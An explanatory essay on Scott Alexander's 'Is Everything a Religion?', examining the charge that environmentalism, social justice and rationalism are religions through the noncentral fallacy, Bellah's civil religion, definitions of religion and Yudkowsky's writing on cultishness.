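# Scott Alexander's "Is Everything a Religion?" and the charge that AI risk is a religion

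## What does "Is Everything a Religion?" argue?

*Is Everything A Religion?* is a short essay that Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 25 March 2015. Alexander (full name Scott Alexander Siskind) is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote on Slate Star Codex about medicine, philosophy, politics and other subjects from 2013 to 2020, and started its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. Slate Star Codex became one of the main meeting places of the rationalist community, the people and groups that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. The essay is about the religion charge, the common practice of criticizing a secular movement by calling it "a religion". Alexander first shows that anyone can make the charge fit anything. He then admits that some movements do seem more religious than others, tries to identify what makes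 them seem so, and concludes that "religion" is a bad name for it.

Alexander was responding to a comment by Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, who wrote beneath one of Slate Star Codex's regular links posts that environmentalism is a religion. In Alexander's summary, Raymond says environmentalism has sins (wasting energy, driving SUVs), taboos (genetically modified food), an apocalypse (global warming) and rituals (the weekly recycling). The comparison was not new in 2015. The economist Paul Rubin, in *Environmentalism As Religion* (2010), had already named Earth Day as the holy day and organic food as the counterpart of fish on Friday. Rubin conceded that environmentalists have no prayer, but he counted recycling among "self-sacrificing rituals that are not particularly useful". That phrase shows the purpose of the comparison, since a ritual is something people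 do whether or not it works. A post at First Things (2010) welcomed Stephen Asma's article "Green Guilt", in which leaving the lights on takes the place of sin and corporate chief executives take the place of Satan.

### A charge that fits everything

Raymond's comment reminded Alexander of an article that called transhumanism a religion. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.) He then lists other things that writers have called religions: social justice, liberalism, conservatism, libertarianism, communism, capitalism, Ayn Rand's Objectivism, Apple, and the operating system UNIX, with Linux as its Protestant Reformation. Since the list includes both liberalism and conservatism, and both communism and capitalism, a person who treats the charge as a reason to reject a view has a reason to reject both sides of most political disputes.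 The essay mentions transhumanism in only one sentence. It does not discuss AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe up to human extinction, so applying Alexander's argument to that subject extends it.

He next looked for the least religious things he could think of, practical disciplines with measurable results and as little ideology as possible. He chose investing and medicine, his own profession, and described both in religious terms. Investors try to please a mysterious deity, the market. They follow gurus such as Warren Buffett and the television stock-picker Jim Cramer, and they hope for a blissful afterlife, a comfortable retirement. Patients submit to a yearly examination, observe taboos on smoking and overeating, hear warnings against the heretics of alternative medicine, and visit white-robed priests who consult a scripture (Harrison's, a standard medical textbook).

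His third case is the rule against stepping in front of buses. People treat the rule as binding, so it can be called a commandment, which makes breaking it a sin and keeping it a virtue. Looking both ways before every crossing becomes a ritual. Crossing guards, who demand obedience, become priests, and crosswalks, which are set apart for crossing, become holy places. The virtuous are blessed with reaching the other side, and the wicked suffer a terrible vengeance. No single substitution of a religious word for an ordinary one is outrageous, but together they give a piece of road safety most of the trappings of a faith. Buses are as dangerous as before, so the new description gives readers no reason to be less wary of them.

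From these cases Alexander draws a template of seven questions, in which a yes to any one is enough to produce a religion:

| Question about the movement | What a yes becomes |
|---|---|
| Are some of its people famous? | "Gurus" |
| Has anyone written books about it? | "Scriptures" |
| Does it recommend a regular activity? | "Rituals" |
| Does it recommend any activity at all? | A "commandment" |
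| Does it count something as bad? | "Sin" |
| Does it hope for a better world, or fear a worse one? | An "eschatology", a doctrine about how the world or history will end |
| Does the speaker disagree with it? | "Faith" |

Described this way, Raymond's four headings reduce to three properties. Sins and taboos are both things that environmentalists consider bad, the ritual is a weekly chore, and the apocalypse is a fear that the world will get worse. Most campaigns against anything have all three.

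An argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning would also establish something nobody accepts. The religion charge infers from a movement's sins, rituals and apocalypse that its members hold their beliefs for bad reasons. But avoiding buses has the same kind of features, and people have excellent reasons to avoid buses, so the features don't show that a belief is held for bad reasons. The point can also be put in terms of probability, though Alexander does not do so. Let E be the observation that a movement has famous figures, books, rules and things it deplores, and let R be the hypothesis that its members believe without good reason. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds on R by P(E | R) / P(E | not R), which is how much likelier E is if R is true than if R is false. If E holds nearly everywhere, that ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. Environmentalism could still be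 a religion, and its members could still be credulous, but a critic would need other evidence to show it.

"Faith," the entry about disagreement, is the only one in the table that accuses anyone of irrationality. Plenty of sensible undertakings have books and rules. In Alexander's wording, the critic has "already determined all the evidence is against" the movement and infers that its members must believe on faith. But the religion charge was supposed to help persuade us that the evidence is against the movement, so the argument is circular. It also makes the label "religion" depend on whether the speaker opposes or supports the movement.

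### The second thoughts

Alexander begins the essay's second part by saying his own critique goes a little too far. If Communists sacrifice animals to statues of Mao and require everyone to own and respect the Little Red Book (the pocket collection of Mao's sayings), it is not enough to reply that every movement has famous people and books. The joke about crossing guards works because nobody sacrifices anything to a crossing guard. Resemblance to religion comes in degrees, and a critic may have noticed something real that the template doesn't capture. From this point on, Alexander attempts what this report calls a religion comparison, which describes or explains a movement by comparing it with religions, without implying a verdict.

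Alexander argues mainly by contrasting environmentalism and social justice with gun control and abortion rights. He regards all four as equally important causes of the American left, so neither political allegiance nor importance can explain the difference he feels. He can imagine a person whose philosophy of life is a passion for the environment, or a wedding speaker who praises a couple's shared passion for social justice, but the same sentences sound absurd to him with gun control or abortion rights substituted. Environmentalism and social justice have each produced whole genres of art and literature, and he knows people who consume little else, though he would find it creepy if all of someone's art had a pro-choice theme. He also knows people with almost no friends outside one of the two movements, and doubts that gun control has many supporters like that. He has no stereotype of someone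 "fanatical about gun control", but "fanatical about the environment" makes him picture a complete person, with granola, yoga and a dreamcatcher in the window of the Prius.

All of this is intuition, as Alexander says. Readers can test the bus case by repeating it themselves, but the wedding speech and the circles of friends record only what one American blogger finds easy to imagine or has seen among his acquaintances. He cites no survey of anyone's friends or reading. The two pairs also differ in breadth, as a reader objected beneath the essay, since environmentalism is a whole field of politics and gun control is a single policy issue. The choice of examples probably deserves little weight. Still, the contrast shows a difference that the seven questions miss. Gun control fits the template easily, with its famous advocates, books, rules and evils, but it has much less influence than environmentalism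 does on whom its supporters marry, what they read and whom they see at the weekend.

### Religion or culture?

Alexander says that art, stereotypes and closed circles of friends sound a little like religion, but even more like culture, or at least subculture. He supports this with traditions in which religion and culture are hard to tell apart. Shinto, as he describes it, is more a collection of things Japanese people do than a set of claims about the universe. Hinduism is several religions grouped together because they belong to India. Judaism has a fairly coherent creed, but the line between Jewish religion and Jewish culture is still fuzzy. He concludes that religion as something separate from culture is mostly a Western idea, which arose when Christianity spread beyond the societies where it began and left "culture" to mean food and costumes. He makes these large historical claims in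 one paragraph and gives no sources for them. A year later, in *A Theory About Religion* (2016), he described ancient religion as blending into every other part of ancient life, while noting that he had no training as a historian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* gives Alexander some support. People now commonly use "religion" for a class of social practices, such as Judaism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism, but the concept did not originally have that meaning. If the category is that recent and local, then asking whether environmentalism is a religion or a culture relies on a distinction that many societies never drew.

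The example Alexander relies on most is American culture. He says Americans have rituals (the Pledge of Allegiance), holidays (the Fourth of July), saints (George Washington and Benjamin Franklin), myths (Paul Bunyan and Johnny Appleseed), revered founding documents and hymns, including "Yankee Doodle". These are usually called civil religion, the practices and symbols through which a nation honours itself. Alexander questions that name. He suggests that perhaps we should stop accusing every culture of turning into a religion and admit that our idea of religion owes a lot to culture.

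The phrase "civil religion" has a longer history than the essay mentions. Rousseau coined it in *The Social Contract* for a short public creed: God exists, there is a life to come, virtue will be rewarded and vice punished, and the state will not tolerate religious intolerance. The sociologist Robert Bellah applied it to the United States in *Civil religion in America* (1967), using many of the same examples as Alexander. Bellah describes the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution as "sacred scriptures" and Washington as a Moses who led his people out of tyranny. In his account, the Civil War added themes of sacrifice and rebirth, with Lincoln as the martyr. Memorial Day, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July make up a ritual calendar that the public schools help to keep.

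Yet Bellah insists on the word "religion", which Alexander wants to drop. "There seems no other word for it," he writes. One of his reasons is the role of God, which Alexander's list leaves out. Every president up to then had referred to God at his inauguration, except Washington in his brief second address, and none had mentioned Christ. Bellah takes these references to mean that there is a standard above the will of the people, so the people can be wrong and a president can owe obedience to something higher than a majority. He denies that the civil religion is worship of the nation. On Bellah's account, American civil religion is a weaker example of mere culture than Alexander makes it, because a belief about God is part of what holds it together. It is also a poor precedent for calling environmentalism a religion because of Earth Day and recycling bins, since those are observances that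 don't involve a god.

Bellah agrees with Alexander about the history of the concept, though. In a note, he says scholars failed to notice the American case earlier because of a "peculiarly Western" idea of religion as a body to which a person belongs exclusively. He contrasts this with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that every group has a religious dimension, which he thinks would seem obvious in southern or eastern Asia. Both writers see no sharp line between religion and culture, but they draw opposite conclusions about vocabulary. Alexander calls the whole mixture culture, while Bellah finds religion in every group and doesn't mean it as an insult.

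The second policy caused problems for Bellah. His 1967 article set off what the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Civil Religion* describes as an "almost unprecedented burst of excitement" among scholars. But in Bellah and Hammond's *Religion and the Legitimation of the American Republic* (1978), he also recalled passionate opposition, including from critics who said he had invented something that did not exist. *Robert Bellah's Legacy and a Lingering Question* (2013), a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, quotes an email in which he told a writer who had built a book around the article that he hoped to avoid association with the term "civil religion."

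### Communities, and the case against the word

Yudkowsky had written that every cause wants to be a cult. Alexander dislikes the connotations and proposes saying instead that every cause wants to be a community. Communities share values, make rules, have heroes and hierarchies, and shun people who do not fit, and he finds that environmentalism and social justice do all of these things. But this is another checklist, and a rowing club would also meet most of these criteria. "Community" is about as elastic as "religion", though stretching it does less harm because calling a cause a community does not discredit its arguments.

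He then concedes a good deal to the accuser. Communities like these give members a place among other people and also tell them what is true. Members therefore take evidence against the core beliefs as an attack on who they are, and they risk becoming "mind-killed", rationalist slang for losing the ability to think about a question because it has become a matter of loyalty. Alexander does not think this differs much from what happens to religious fanatics, and he even allows that someone could call "religion" the perfect name for a culture built on shared belief. He doesn't argue for any of this, and he assumes his readers already know the mechanism. It is still the essay's most serious criticism of such movements, and the jokes about buses don't answer it.

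Alexander objects to the word's other implications. Calling a movement a religion also suggests that its members think magically, prefer blind faith to reason, and arrived at their world-view by playing "Bible Mad Libs". Mad Libs is a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made story, so the accusation is that they kept the biblical plot and changed the nouns. A group can treat criticism as an attack without doing any of those things. Alexander calls this mistake "the Worst Argument In The World", or the noncentral fallacy, which means judging something by the typical members of its category even though it lacks the features that justify the judgment. He prefers the terms "movement" or "belief-based community".

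The advice applies only if "religion" carries those connotations for the people using it. Bellah thought American civil religion had its own seriousness and deserved the same care as any other, so he could have kept using the word. The advice is also only about vocabulary. A critic who follows it can still say that environmentalists, or the members of any other movement, take contrary evidence as an insult, but will have to give examples.

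## What goes wrong when "religion" is used to dismiss a movement?

Alexander described the noncentral fallacy on LessWrong in 2012, three years before the essay. People commit it when they argue that because X belongs to a category "whose archetypal member gives us a certain emotional reaction", we should react to X the same way, even though X is not a central member. He admitted that this sounds dumb in the abstract, but he thought it accounted for a large share of the bad arguments in politics, philosophy and culture.

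### "But King was a criminal"

His main example is a proposal to put up a statue of Martin Luther King Jr. for his nonviolent resistance to racism. An opponent objects that King was a criminal. The objection has four steps:

1. A criminal is someone who breaks the law, and King knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. So King belongs to the category.
2. The typical criminal is a mugger or a bank robber, who acts from greed, preys on innocent people and weakens society.
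3. We dislike muggers and bank robbers for those reasons.
4. So we should dislike King, and not build the statue.

The mistake comes at the last step, because none of the reasons for disliking muggers applies to King. But most people instinctively deny the first step, that King was a criminal. That step is true, so the discussion turns from the statue to King's police record, and his defenders lose the argument. The better answer is that King was the good kind of criminal, but that sounds silly in front of an audience.

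In a subtler version, the unusual case shares some of the bad features but has benefits that outweigh them. Alexander's example is "taxation is theft". A tax collector takes money without consent, as a burglar does, but the money may pay for a government that is worth more than it costs. Someone who calls taxation "theft" can skip that comparison. Alexander also warned that a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and said he held some of the positions whose slogans he criticized.

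The religion charge is weaker than the objection to King in one respect, because anyone can check whether King broke the law. "Theft" and "murder" are legal categories too, as *The non-central fallacy and law* (2021) points out. A critic who calls environmentalism a religion has no legal record to cite, and the seven-question template shows how easily anything can qualify as a religion. The critic can therefore be wrong to call a movement a religion, as well as wrong to dismiss it for being one.

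The charge also combines two mistakes, the non-central fallacy and judging ideas by the people who hold them. A reader of Matthew Barnett's *Defending the non-central fallacy* (2021), a partial defence of such arguments, complained that the King example does the same, because a man's crimes have no bearing on whether his ideas are right. Bloch's theorem is no less true because the mathematician André Bloch was a murderer. The complaint is a little unfair to Alexander, because the opponent in his example is arguing about a statue rather than King's ideas. But it fits the religion charge well, because the critic there starts with how environmentalists behave and ends up doubting whether the planet is warming.

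### Environmentalism, feature by feature

*Revisiting Non-centrality*, another LessWrong post, recommends listing how a case is typical of its category and how it isn't. For the claim that Martin Luther King was a criminal, lawbreaking is typical of the category, while his unselfish motives and the injustice of the laws he broke are not. A reader can do the same for "environmentalism is a religion", and also note what each feature would show about the movement's claims.

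| What people expect of a religion | Does environmentalism have it? | What would that show about its claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Supernatural belief | Mostly not, though some environmentalists speak of nature as a being with purposes | It would discredit any claim that depended on it |
| Faith without evidence | Disputed, and the answer varies from claim to claim | It would remove the believers' grounds for the claim |
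| Ritual | Yes, such as weekly recycling | Nothing, unless the ritual is useless |
| Community | Yes | Nothing directly, though members may resist contrary evidence |
| Moral code | Yes | Nothing |

Environmentalism plainly has three of the five features, and those three do little or nothing to weaken its claims. The other two would seriously weaken them, but a critic has to prove those separately, because they don't follow from the fact that environmentalists recycle.

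A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay divided environmentalists into three groups: those who want a greener, small-town life, those who want to conserve nature for human use, and those who think nature has value in itself and needs protection from humans. The reader found something like a deity, usually "Mother Nature", only in the third group. Another reader replied that nobody needs a goddess, or any religious feeling, to value nature for itself. Even if some environmentalists do worship nature, that doesn't affect the measurements of carbon dioxide.

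Whether environmentalists believe things on faith is harder to settle, as a story from the same comments shows. A reader at a state park campground that seemed to have no recycling bins suggested that burying a plastic bottle might do less damage than trucking it about 80 miles to a depot and shipping it to China. The reader's girlfriend insisted that this was impossible, and that she needed no scientific or logistical knowledge to be sure. That looks like faith, but it is one person's faith about one bottle and is no evidence about the greenhouse effect. Another reader later argued that she was basically right anyway, because buried plastic stays intact for years and then breaks into particles that keep doing harm.

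The recycling example supports the argument only if recycling doesn't work, as Rubin implied when he called such rituals not particularly useful. One reader said that recycling has basically no environmental benefit except in a few special cases, perhaps batteries. Another replied that the discouraging figures seemed to come mostly from very old studies, and cited current British prices for used plastic. Costs and prices can settle a dispute like this without anyone first deciding what a religion is.

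Raymond's heading on the apocalypse needs the same treatment. One reader remarked that a person who worries about a loaded gun pointed at their face does not have an eschatology. Another objected that environmentalists had predicted one doom after another, from overpopulation to global cooling. Alexander replied that predictions of catastrophe often come true, and that a Native American who announced the end of the world in 1491 would have been exaggerating only slightly. The objector answered that environmentalists made such predictions too often. This is a better argument than the religion charge, because someone could test it by listing the forecasts and counting the failures, leaving out any disaster that people acted in time to prevent. The objector gave examples but did not do this count.

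### Replacing the word

Alexander's advice to say "movement" removes the insult. A stricter test is to take out "religion", put in the specific accusation, and ask what evidence the new sentence needs. "Environmentalism is a religion" might become any of these:

- Environmentalists have a moral code.
- Environmentalists recycle every week although it does no good.
- Environmentalists would go on believing in global warming whatever the measurements showed.
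- The planet is not warming.

The claim that environmentalists have a moral code needs no proof and doesn't discredit them. The complaint about recycling requires figures on waste, the complaint about stubbornness requires evidence about people, and the denial of warming requires evidence about the climate. A critic who calls environmentalism a religion can suggest all four claims while having shown only the first.

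One of Alexander's readers used a version of this test, mentally replacing "X is a religion" with "X's followers are fanatics." The reader thought this captured the core of the criticism and avoided arguing over definitions, though it was more confrontational. The replacement is an improvement, but "fanatic" is also a category whose typical member is repellent, so the critic still has to say what the fanatics do.

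Another reader thought the connotations were deserved. This reader took Raymond to be accusing environmentalists of magical thinking and blind faith, and argued that anyone who calls that unfair has to show that environmentalists behave substantially better than religious people do. The reader had volunteered for a Christian environmental charity and found the magical thinking about God far less noticeable there than the magical thinking about the environment. This is a fair reply to Alexander's complaint about tone. It also passes the replacement test, since it gives a specific accusation and some evidence, though only from one volunteer at one charity. But the person making an accusation should have to support it, rather than the person disputing it. Here the support comes from what the volunteer saw, and the word "religion" adds nothing to it.

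Better evidence would come from asking environmentalists questions whose answers could embarrass them. One reader first asks what they think of nuclear power, to see whether they compare it with coal, which the reader considers scientific, or recoil from it as impure. Others pointed out that people can oppose nuclear power because of accidents, weapons proliferation or the industry's record of promising too much, so the questioner has to consider their reasons as well as their position.

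### When believers make the charge

Everything so far assumes that listeners think badly of religion. Nearly everyone dislikes muggers, but billions of people happily belong to a religion. The first commenter beneath the essay found it strange that religious people make the charge too. First Things, which welcomed the article on green guilt in a post, is a religious journal.

The replies offered several explanations. One was that believers tend to regard their own religion as true and well supported and all the others as irrational, so by "a religion" they mean one of the false ones. Another reader said that believers and atheists fear different things when they hear environmentalism called a religion. Believers hear that it sets something above God and stay away to remain faithful, while atheists hear that it is unreasonable and stay away to remain rational. A Catholic reader said that many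 Protestant fundamentalists use "religion" for man-made works and rituals, the sort of thing they think Catholics practise, and don't apply the word to their own belief in the Gospel.

These are guesses by readers, none of whom cites a study of how believers use the word. The guesses do explain how a devout Christian and an atheist can both accept that "environmentalism is a religion" while agreeing on very little else. When "religion" is replaced with what the Christian means by it, the claim is that environmentalists give nature a devotion they owe to God. That is a serious charge for anyone who believes in God, but a Christian can make it against some environmentalists and still accept everything climate scientists report. An atheist wouldn't object to idolatry. The atheist's complaint is that religion means belief without reasons, which would count against the Christian too.

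### Is it always a fallacy?

Some people object to a movement simply because it resembles a religion. One of Alexander's readers, who had escaped a fairly fundamentalist upbringing, half-seriously proposed that anything that brings on a panic attack is a religion. Someone with that history might want nothing more to do with moral codes and close communities, whatever they teach. Environmentalism has both, so "it's a religion" gives that person a sound reason not to join. Alexander had made a similar allowance in 2012 for a person who refuses ever to steal, even when stealing would do good, because exceptions would make the worst thefts harder to oppose. But a personal reason for staying out of a movement is no evidence against its claims, and it doesn't apply to people who don't share the aversion.

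Barnett goes further. He thinks Alexander described a caricature, and that people who say "X is Y" usually mean that X, on reflection, has the features that make Y bad. Suppose someone says that eating meat is wrong because animal farming is cruelty, and a critic replies that this is the noncentral fallacy, since typical cruelty means torture and child abuse. The reply doesn't answer the argument, because torture is bad because of the involuntary suffering it causes, and farm animals suffer too. Barnett also imagines a tribe that throws people into lava after every eclipse. When anthropologists call this ritual sacrifice, the chief accuses them of the noncentral fallacy, because unjust sacrifice is what other tribes do for false gods.

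Both examples show that people can misuse the name of the fallacy, but they don't make the inference valid. A reader replying to Barnett's post wrote out the meat argument in full. To dismiss it, the meat-eater has to say that cruelty is bad because it hurts humans, and that involuntary suffering doesn't matter in itself. Few people will accept that once it is stated, so the argument against meat holds up, and the discussion moves on to how much protection animals deserve. The argument against King's statue fails when written out the same way. "Environmentalism is a religion" holds up only as far as a critic can show faith or magical thinking behind a particular claim.

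An argument from the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer gives Barnett a stronger defence. Huemer calls taxation theft but doesn't conclude that all taxes must be abolished. He argues that because theft is usually wrong, a government needs a better justification for a tax than it would otherwise. He also says that if it is wrong to steal to pay for an art museum, it is wrong to tax people for one. A critic of environmentalism could similarly argue that religious beliefs usually lack good evidence, so we should demand more evidence from any movement that resembles a religion.

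Judging a movement by its resemblance to religion is reasonable when the resemblance is all we know, but less so as we learn more. Suppose a sceptic has a list of 100 religions and similar movements. Ninety make claims about gods, and the sceptic judges 81 of the ninety to be badly supported. The other ten make measurable claims, and three of the ten are badly supported. Someone who knows only that a movement is on the list should put the chance that its claims are badly supported at 84 per cent. Someone who also knows that the claims are measurable should put it at 30 per cent, and someone who has looked at the measurements no longer needs the list. Another reply to Barnett makes the similar point that arguing from a category works well enough in ordinary cases but fails in disputed ones.

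*Revisiting Non-centrality* raises a more practical concern, that the word "fallacy" shuts down the conversation, because people disagree about which members of a category are central. An environmentalist who replies "noncentral fallacy" to Raymond is answering one dismissive label with another. Naming the features of religion that environmentalism lacks takes longer, but it gives Raymond a specific claim to respond to.

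Environmentalists can also make the opposite error of treating an unusual member of a category as if it didn't belong. Alexander mocked people who avoid the claim that capital punishment is murder by defining murder as unlawful killing. He compared this to defining a criminal as a person who breaks the law and is not Martin Luther King. An environmentalist who says that the movement can't be anything like a religion, because it rests on science, makes much the same mistake. Science supports some of the movement's claims, but members can still hold others, such as those about bottles or nuclear power, in the way the critics describe.

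## When does comparing a movement to a religion tell you something?

Comparing a movement to a religion can be accurate even if everything the movement's members believe is true. Whether the comparison is accurate depends a lot on what "religion" means, and scholars define it in two main ways.

A belief-based definition requires a particular kind of belief. The anthropologist Edward Tylor (1871) thought the minimum was "belief in spiritual beings". A functional definition depends on what a set of practices does for people. For the theologian Paul Tillich, a person's religion was whatever dominant concern organized their values. In the best-known functional definition, from *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, the sociologist Émile Durkheim (1912) called a religion a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things, meaning things "set apart and forbidden", which unites its followers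 in one moral community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this definition mentions only the community, but Durkheim also required the sacred things. A close-knit rowing club is not a religion in his sense unless its members hold something sacred.

Durkheim needed the community to separate religion from magic, which also has myths, ceremonies and prayers, and often calls on the same spirits. A magician's clients may never meet one another, and Durkheim compared their dealings with him to a patient's with a doctor. Medicine, one of Alexander's joke religions, therefore fails Durkheim's definition, because a doctor's patients don't form a community. Neither do people who look both ways before crossing the road. None of the seven questions in Alexander's template is about whether a movement's followers know each other.

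Whether a movement counts as a religion therefore depends on the definition. The table applies three definitions to environmentalism and to one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a Thai villager who wears an amulet and avoids the forest for fear of evil spirits.

| Definition | Is environmentalism a religion? | Is wearing the amulet religion? |
|---|---|---|
| Tylor: belief in spiritual beings | No, except for people who think of nature as a spirit | Yes |
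| Durkheim: sacred things and a moral community | Perhaps, for close-knit groups that treat wilderness as sacred | No, it is magic |
| Tillich: the concern that organizes a person's values | Yes, for people who build their lives around it | No, it is an everyday concern |

Another approach is to count features. The Encyclopedia gives a sample list of five: belief in unobservable beings or powers, ethical norms, worship, benefits participants expect for themselves, and a sense of being a distinct community. Anything with at least three counts as a religion. Environmentalism clearly has the norms and often has the community, which makes it what the Encyclopedia calls a "quasi-religion". Quasi-religions may be the most interesting things to compare with religions.

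None of these definitions is neutral. Petty (2016) argues in *The legal conception of "religion"* that treating religion as mainly a matter of belief reflects a Christian, largely Protestant outlook and measures everything else by its resemblance to Protestantism. Functional definitions have a different fault. If religion is whatever holds a community together, then every society has one by definition, and calling environmentalism a religion only repeats that it holds people together.

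A comparison tells us more if it names a process that works in religions and should work the same way in the movement, and if that process predicts something that nobody used in drawing the comparison. Alexander's 2015 essay describes one such process, in which members of close communities take contrary evidence personally. If Alexander is right, then of two people equally sure that nuclear power is dangerous, the one who would lose friends by changing sides should be slower to respond to good evidence. A survey could test this prediction and find it false. Comparing weekly recycling to a weekly church service gives us no new prediction to test, because the weekly habit is what suggested the comparison.

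### Social justice and Protestantism

A Slate Star Codex reader commenting on the 2015 essay made one of the more precise comparisons. Catholics believe in supererogation, good deeds beyond what God requires. Protestants reject the idea because they think a person who has done everything God commands has still only done their duty. The reader saw the Protestant attitude in social justice, where the most anyone can do is the minimum expected of a decent human being, and people who want credit for more are "asking for cookies".

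Alexander replied that people celebrate Martin Luther King for doing more than the minimum, while someone who boasts of returning a black person's greeting needs to hear that this is the minimum. His main objection was that every moral philosophy has to include a position on whether good deeds beyond duty exist, and a critic can trace a yes to Catholicism and a no to Protestantism. Another reader added that people make the same comparison using other contrasts, such as formal hierarchy or none, a living tradition or a fixed rulebook, and ornate or plain taste.

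The first reader answered that the two choices are not equally common. Islam counts extra daily prayers and extra charity as going beyond duty, and the reader could think of no popular religion apart from Protestantism that demands everything. This is a good reply, because a match on a rarer trait is stronger evidence. If half of all moral systems refused credit for extra good deeds, an unrelated movement would match Protestantism half the time, so a match would at most double the odds of a real connection. If only one system in twenty refused it, a match could multiply the odds by up to twenty. But the other contrasts matter too, because a critic who can choose among four evenly split contrasts will find at least one match with Protestantism 15 times out of 16 by luck alone.

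Nobody in the exchange explained how the attitude passed from churches to activists. If it came through upbringing, activists from Protestant families should be more reluctant to give credit than activists from Catholic ones, and someone could check that. Other readers offered explanations that don't involve Protestantism. One said that people raised in a racist culture absorb its habits of thought and pick them up again from crime dramas or a racist uncle, so they never finish unlearning them and boasting is premature. Another compared a white person who announces their anti-racism to someone who walks into a Boston bar and tells everyone that they love the Red Sox. This explanation seems at least as likely as descent from Protestantism, and it predicts the same coolness towards boasting in any group that takes its cause for granted, whatever its members' religious background.

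### "How much cultishness and where?"

Yudkowsky (2007) made the comparison with cults in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. The technology site The Register had alleged that Wikipedia's top administrators kept a secret mailing list and were obsessed with banning critics, and that one had banned a productive user on the theory that anyone so productive must be a spy. Yudkowsky argued that, if the story was true, ordinary human nature was enough to explain it, without any hidden flaw in the project of writing an encyclopedia. People favour their own group over outsiders, and they let their admiration for a cause spread to everyone and everything connected with it. He concluded that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting, even if its cause is good or is called "rationality".

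For this reason he thought it a mistake to ask whether a group is a cult. He asked "How much cultishness and where?" instead. Using science as his example, he asked whether journals prefer papers by famous authors and how well blinded reviewing works, in which reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. One prediction is that if reviewers defer to famous names, hiding the names should help unknown authors. Physicists could learn from the result without it discrediting physics.

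The weak point in Yudkowsky's comparison with heat is the air conditioner, which stands for a group's resistance to becoming a cult. If a group stays sane, he can always say that its members must have been resisting, so the theory is testable only where someone measures the resistance separately, as an editor can by recording which papers had blinded reviewers. One of his readers asked for a "cultometer". Another pointed out that the comparison holds strictly only if there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones, which nobody has shown. A third suspected him of overcorrecting, since the quirks of particular leaders may matter too.

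Alexander's substitute, "community", is kinder, but it doesn't suggest that a group will drift into something worse if its members stop paying attention. His point about identity does explain, better than Yudkowsky's essay, why the members might not notice the drift, so his vocabulary works well alongside Yudkowsky's question.

### Alexander's later comparisons

A year after telling people to avoid the word "religion", Alexander published *A Theory About Religion* on Slate Star Codex, which compares American customs with the laws of ancient Israel. Americans won't eat dogs, horses, insects (though Jewish law permits locusts) or, for the most part, pigeons. He doubts that a New Guinea tribe that tried each code for a week could say which was stricter. Americans find their own rules natural but see the ones in Leviticus as impositions.

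He then proposes a mechanism he calls ossification. Around 1000 BC, he suggests, most of Jewish law was what any Israelite considered obvious. Later, as customs changed, conservatives wrote the old ways down and told their children not to doubt them. The rules now needed a justification, and God became that justification. Similarly, thirteenth-century scholasticism was the best account of the world that academics had at the time. The Church made it official doctrine and kept it after everyone else had adopted other ideas.

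Alexander calls this his "crazy theory", but historians could test it. If he is right, the strangest rules of an old religion should look ordinary beside what its neighbours were doing when the rules were written down. People could also apply the theory to a modern movement by watching whether its members keep defending written rules after the reasons for them have disappeared.

Alexander (2019) makes a bolder comparison in *Gay Rites Are Civil Rites*. He had seen the preparations for Easter in Antigua, Guatemala, where rich and poor joined the same processions, and regretted that nothing similar could happen in America. Then he remembered the Fourth of July, and later he watched the San Francisco Pride parade and saw it as essentially a Fourth of July parade, with rainbow stripes on the police cars, politicians waving from their cars, and the Boy Scouts marching as usual. He concluded that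 social justice might be replacing patriotism as the American civil religion. He writes that a religion must tell people who their group is, why it is better than other groups, and why their social system is legitimate, but doesn't need gods or an afterlife.

Alexander's 2015 advice to say "movement" was for people to whom "religion" suggests blind faith and magical thinking. In 2019 he says what he means by "religion", and complains that conservatives who call social justice a religion use an "impoverished definition", roughly a false belief that stupid people hold on faith. He therefore respects the reason for his advice without following it. He now calls himself a big believer in the American civil religion, adopting Bellah's term, which he had questioned in 2015. A careful reader will learn what he means, but a hasty one will come away with "social justice is a religion", one of the charges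 listed at the start of the 2015 essay.

The 2019 essay does contain a mechanism and a forecast. The mechanism is that a religion serving a whole society adapts to what that society needs from it. Christianity took about three hundred years to go from a faith of beggars and prostitutes to the faith of emperors, while gay pride went from a riot against the police to bracelets supporting the sheriff's department in only fifty. Alexander expects social justice to repeat the history of other civil religions quickly, and perhaps to mellow and grow more tolerant once it has absorbed its opponents. But he hedges with several maybes and allows "a decade or a century", so it would be hard to prove him wrong. He had also already seen part of this, the turn towards family values, on banners at the pride parade. One reader noted that the same politicians, companies and local groups turn out for San Francisco's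 Chinese New Year parade, and suggested that parades display civic power. If so, the floats and police cars are weak evidence of a new civil religion.

### Rationalism as a religion

A 2025 essay on LessWrong argued that rationalists themselves behave in practice much like members of a religion, though its author admitted that they have no supernatural beliefs and no prayer. They revere a few texts, especially the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts on how to think. In the author's experience, a rationalist reading group is more like Bible study than a book club. Rationalists also have their own jargon, an end-of-the-world story, schisms, group houses and a winter festival called Secular Solstice. The author counted 226 local groups on LessWrong and put the active core in the thousands, with perhaps half a dozen nonprofits in the Bay Area.

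Most of this is description, and commenters asked what would follow from it. One asked what anyone would do differently if rationalism were a religion. Would they dismiss it, attend every week, or give it military chaplains? Another thought the author had shown only that rationalism is a movement, comparable to veganism or communism.

One exchange shows how such a comparison can become impossible to refute. The essay singled out applying Bayes' theorem as a practice that rationalists especially value. A commenter replied that hardly any posts on LessWrong's front page use it. The author answered that the theorem was a minor detail, and that religions often revere things they don't practise. By that reasoning, the comparison would hold whether rationalists used the theorem constantly, which would count as ritual, or never, which would count as reverence.

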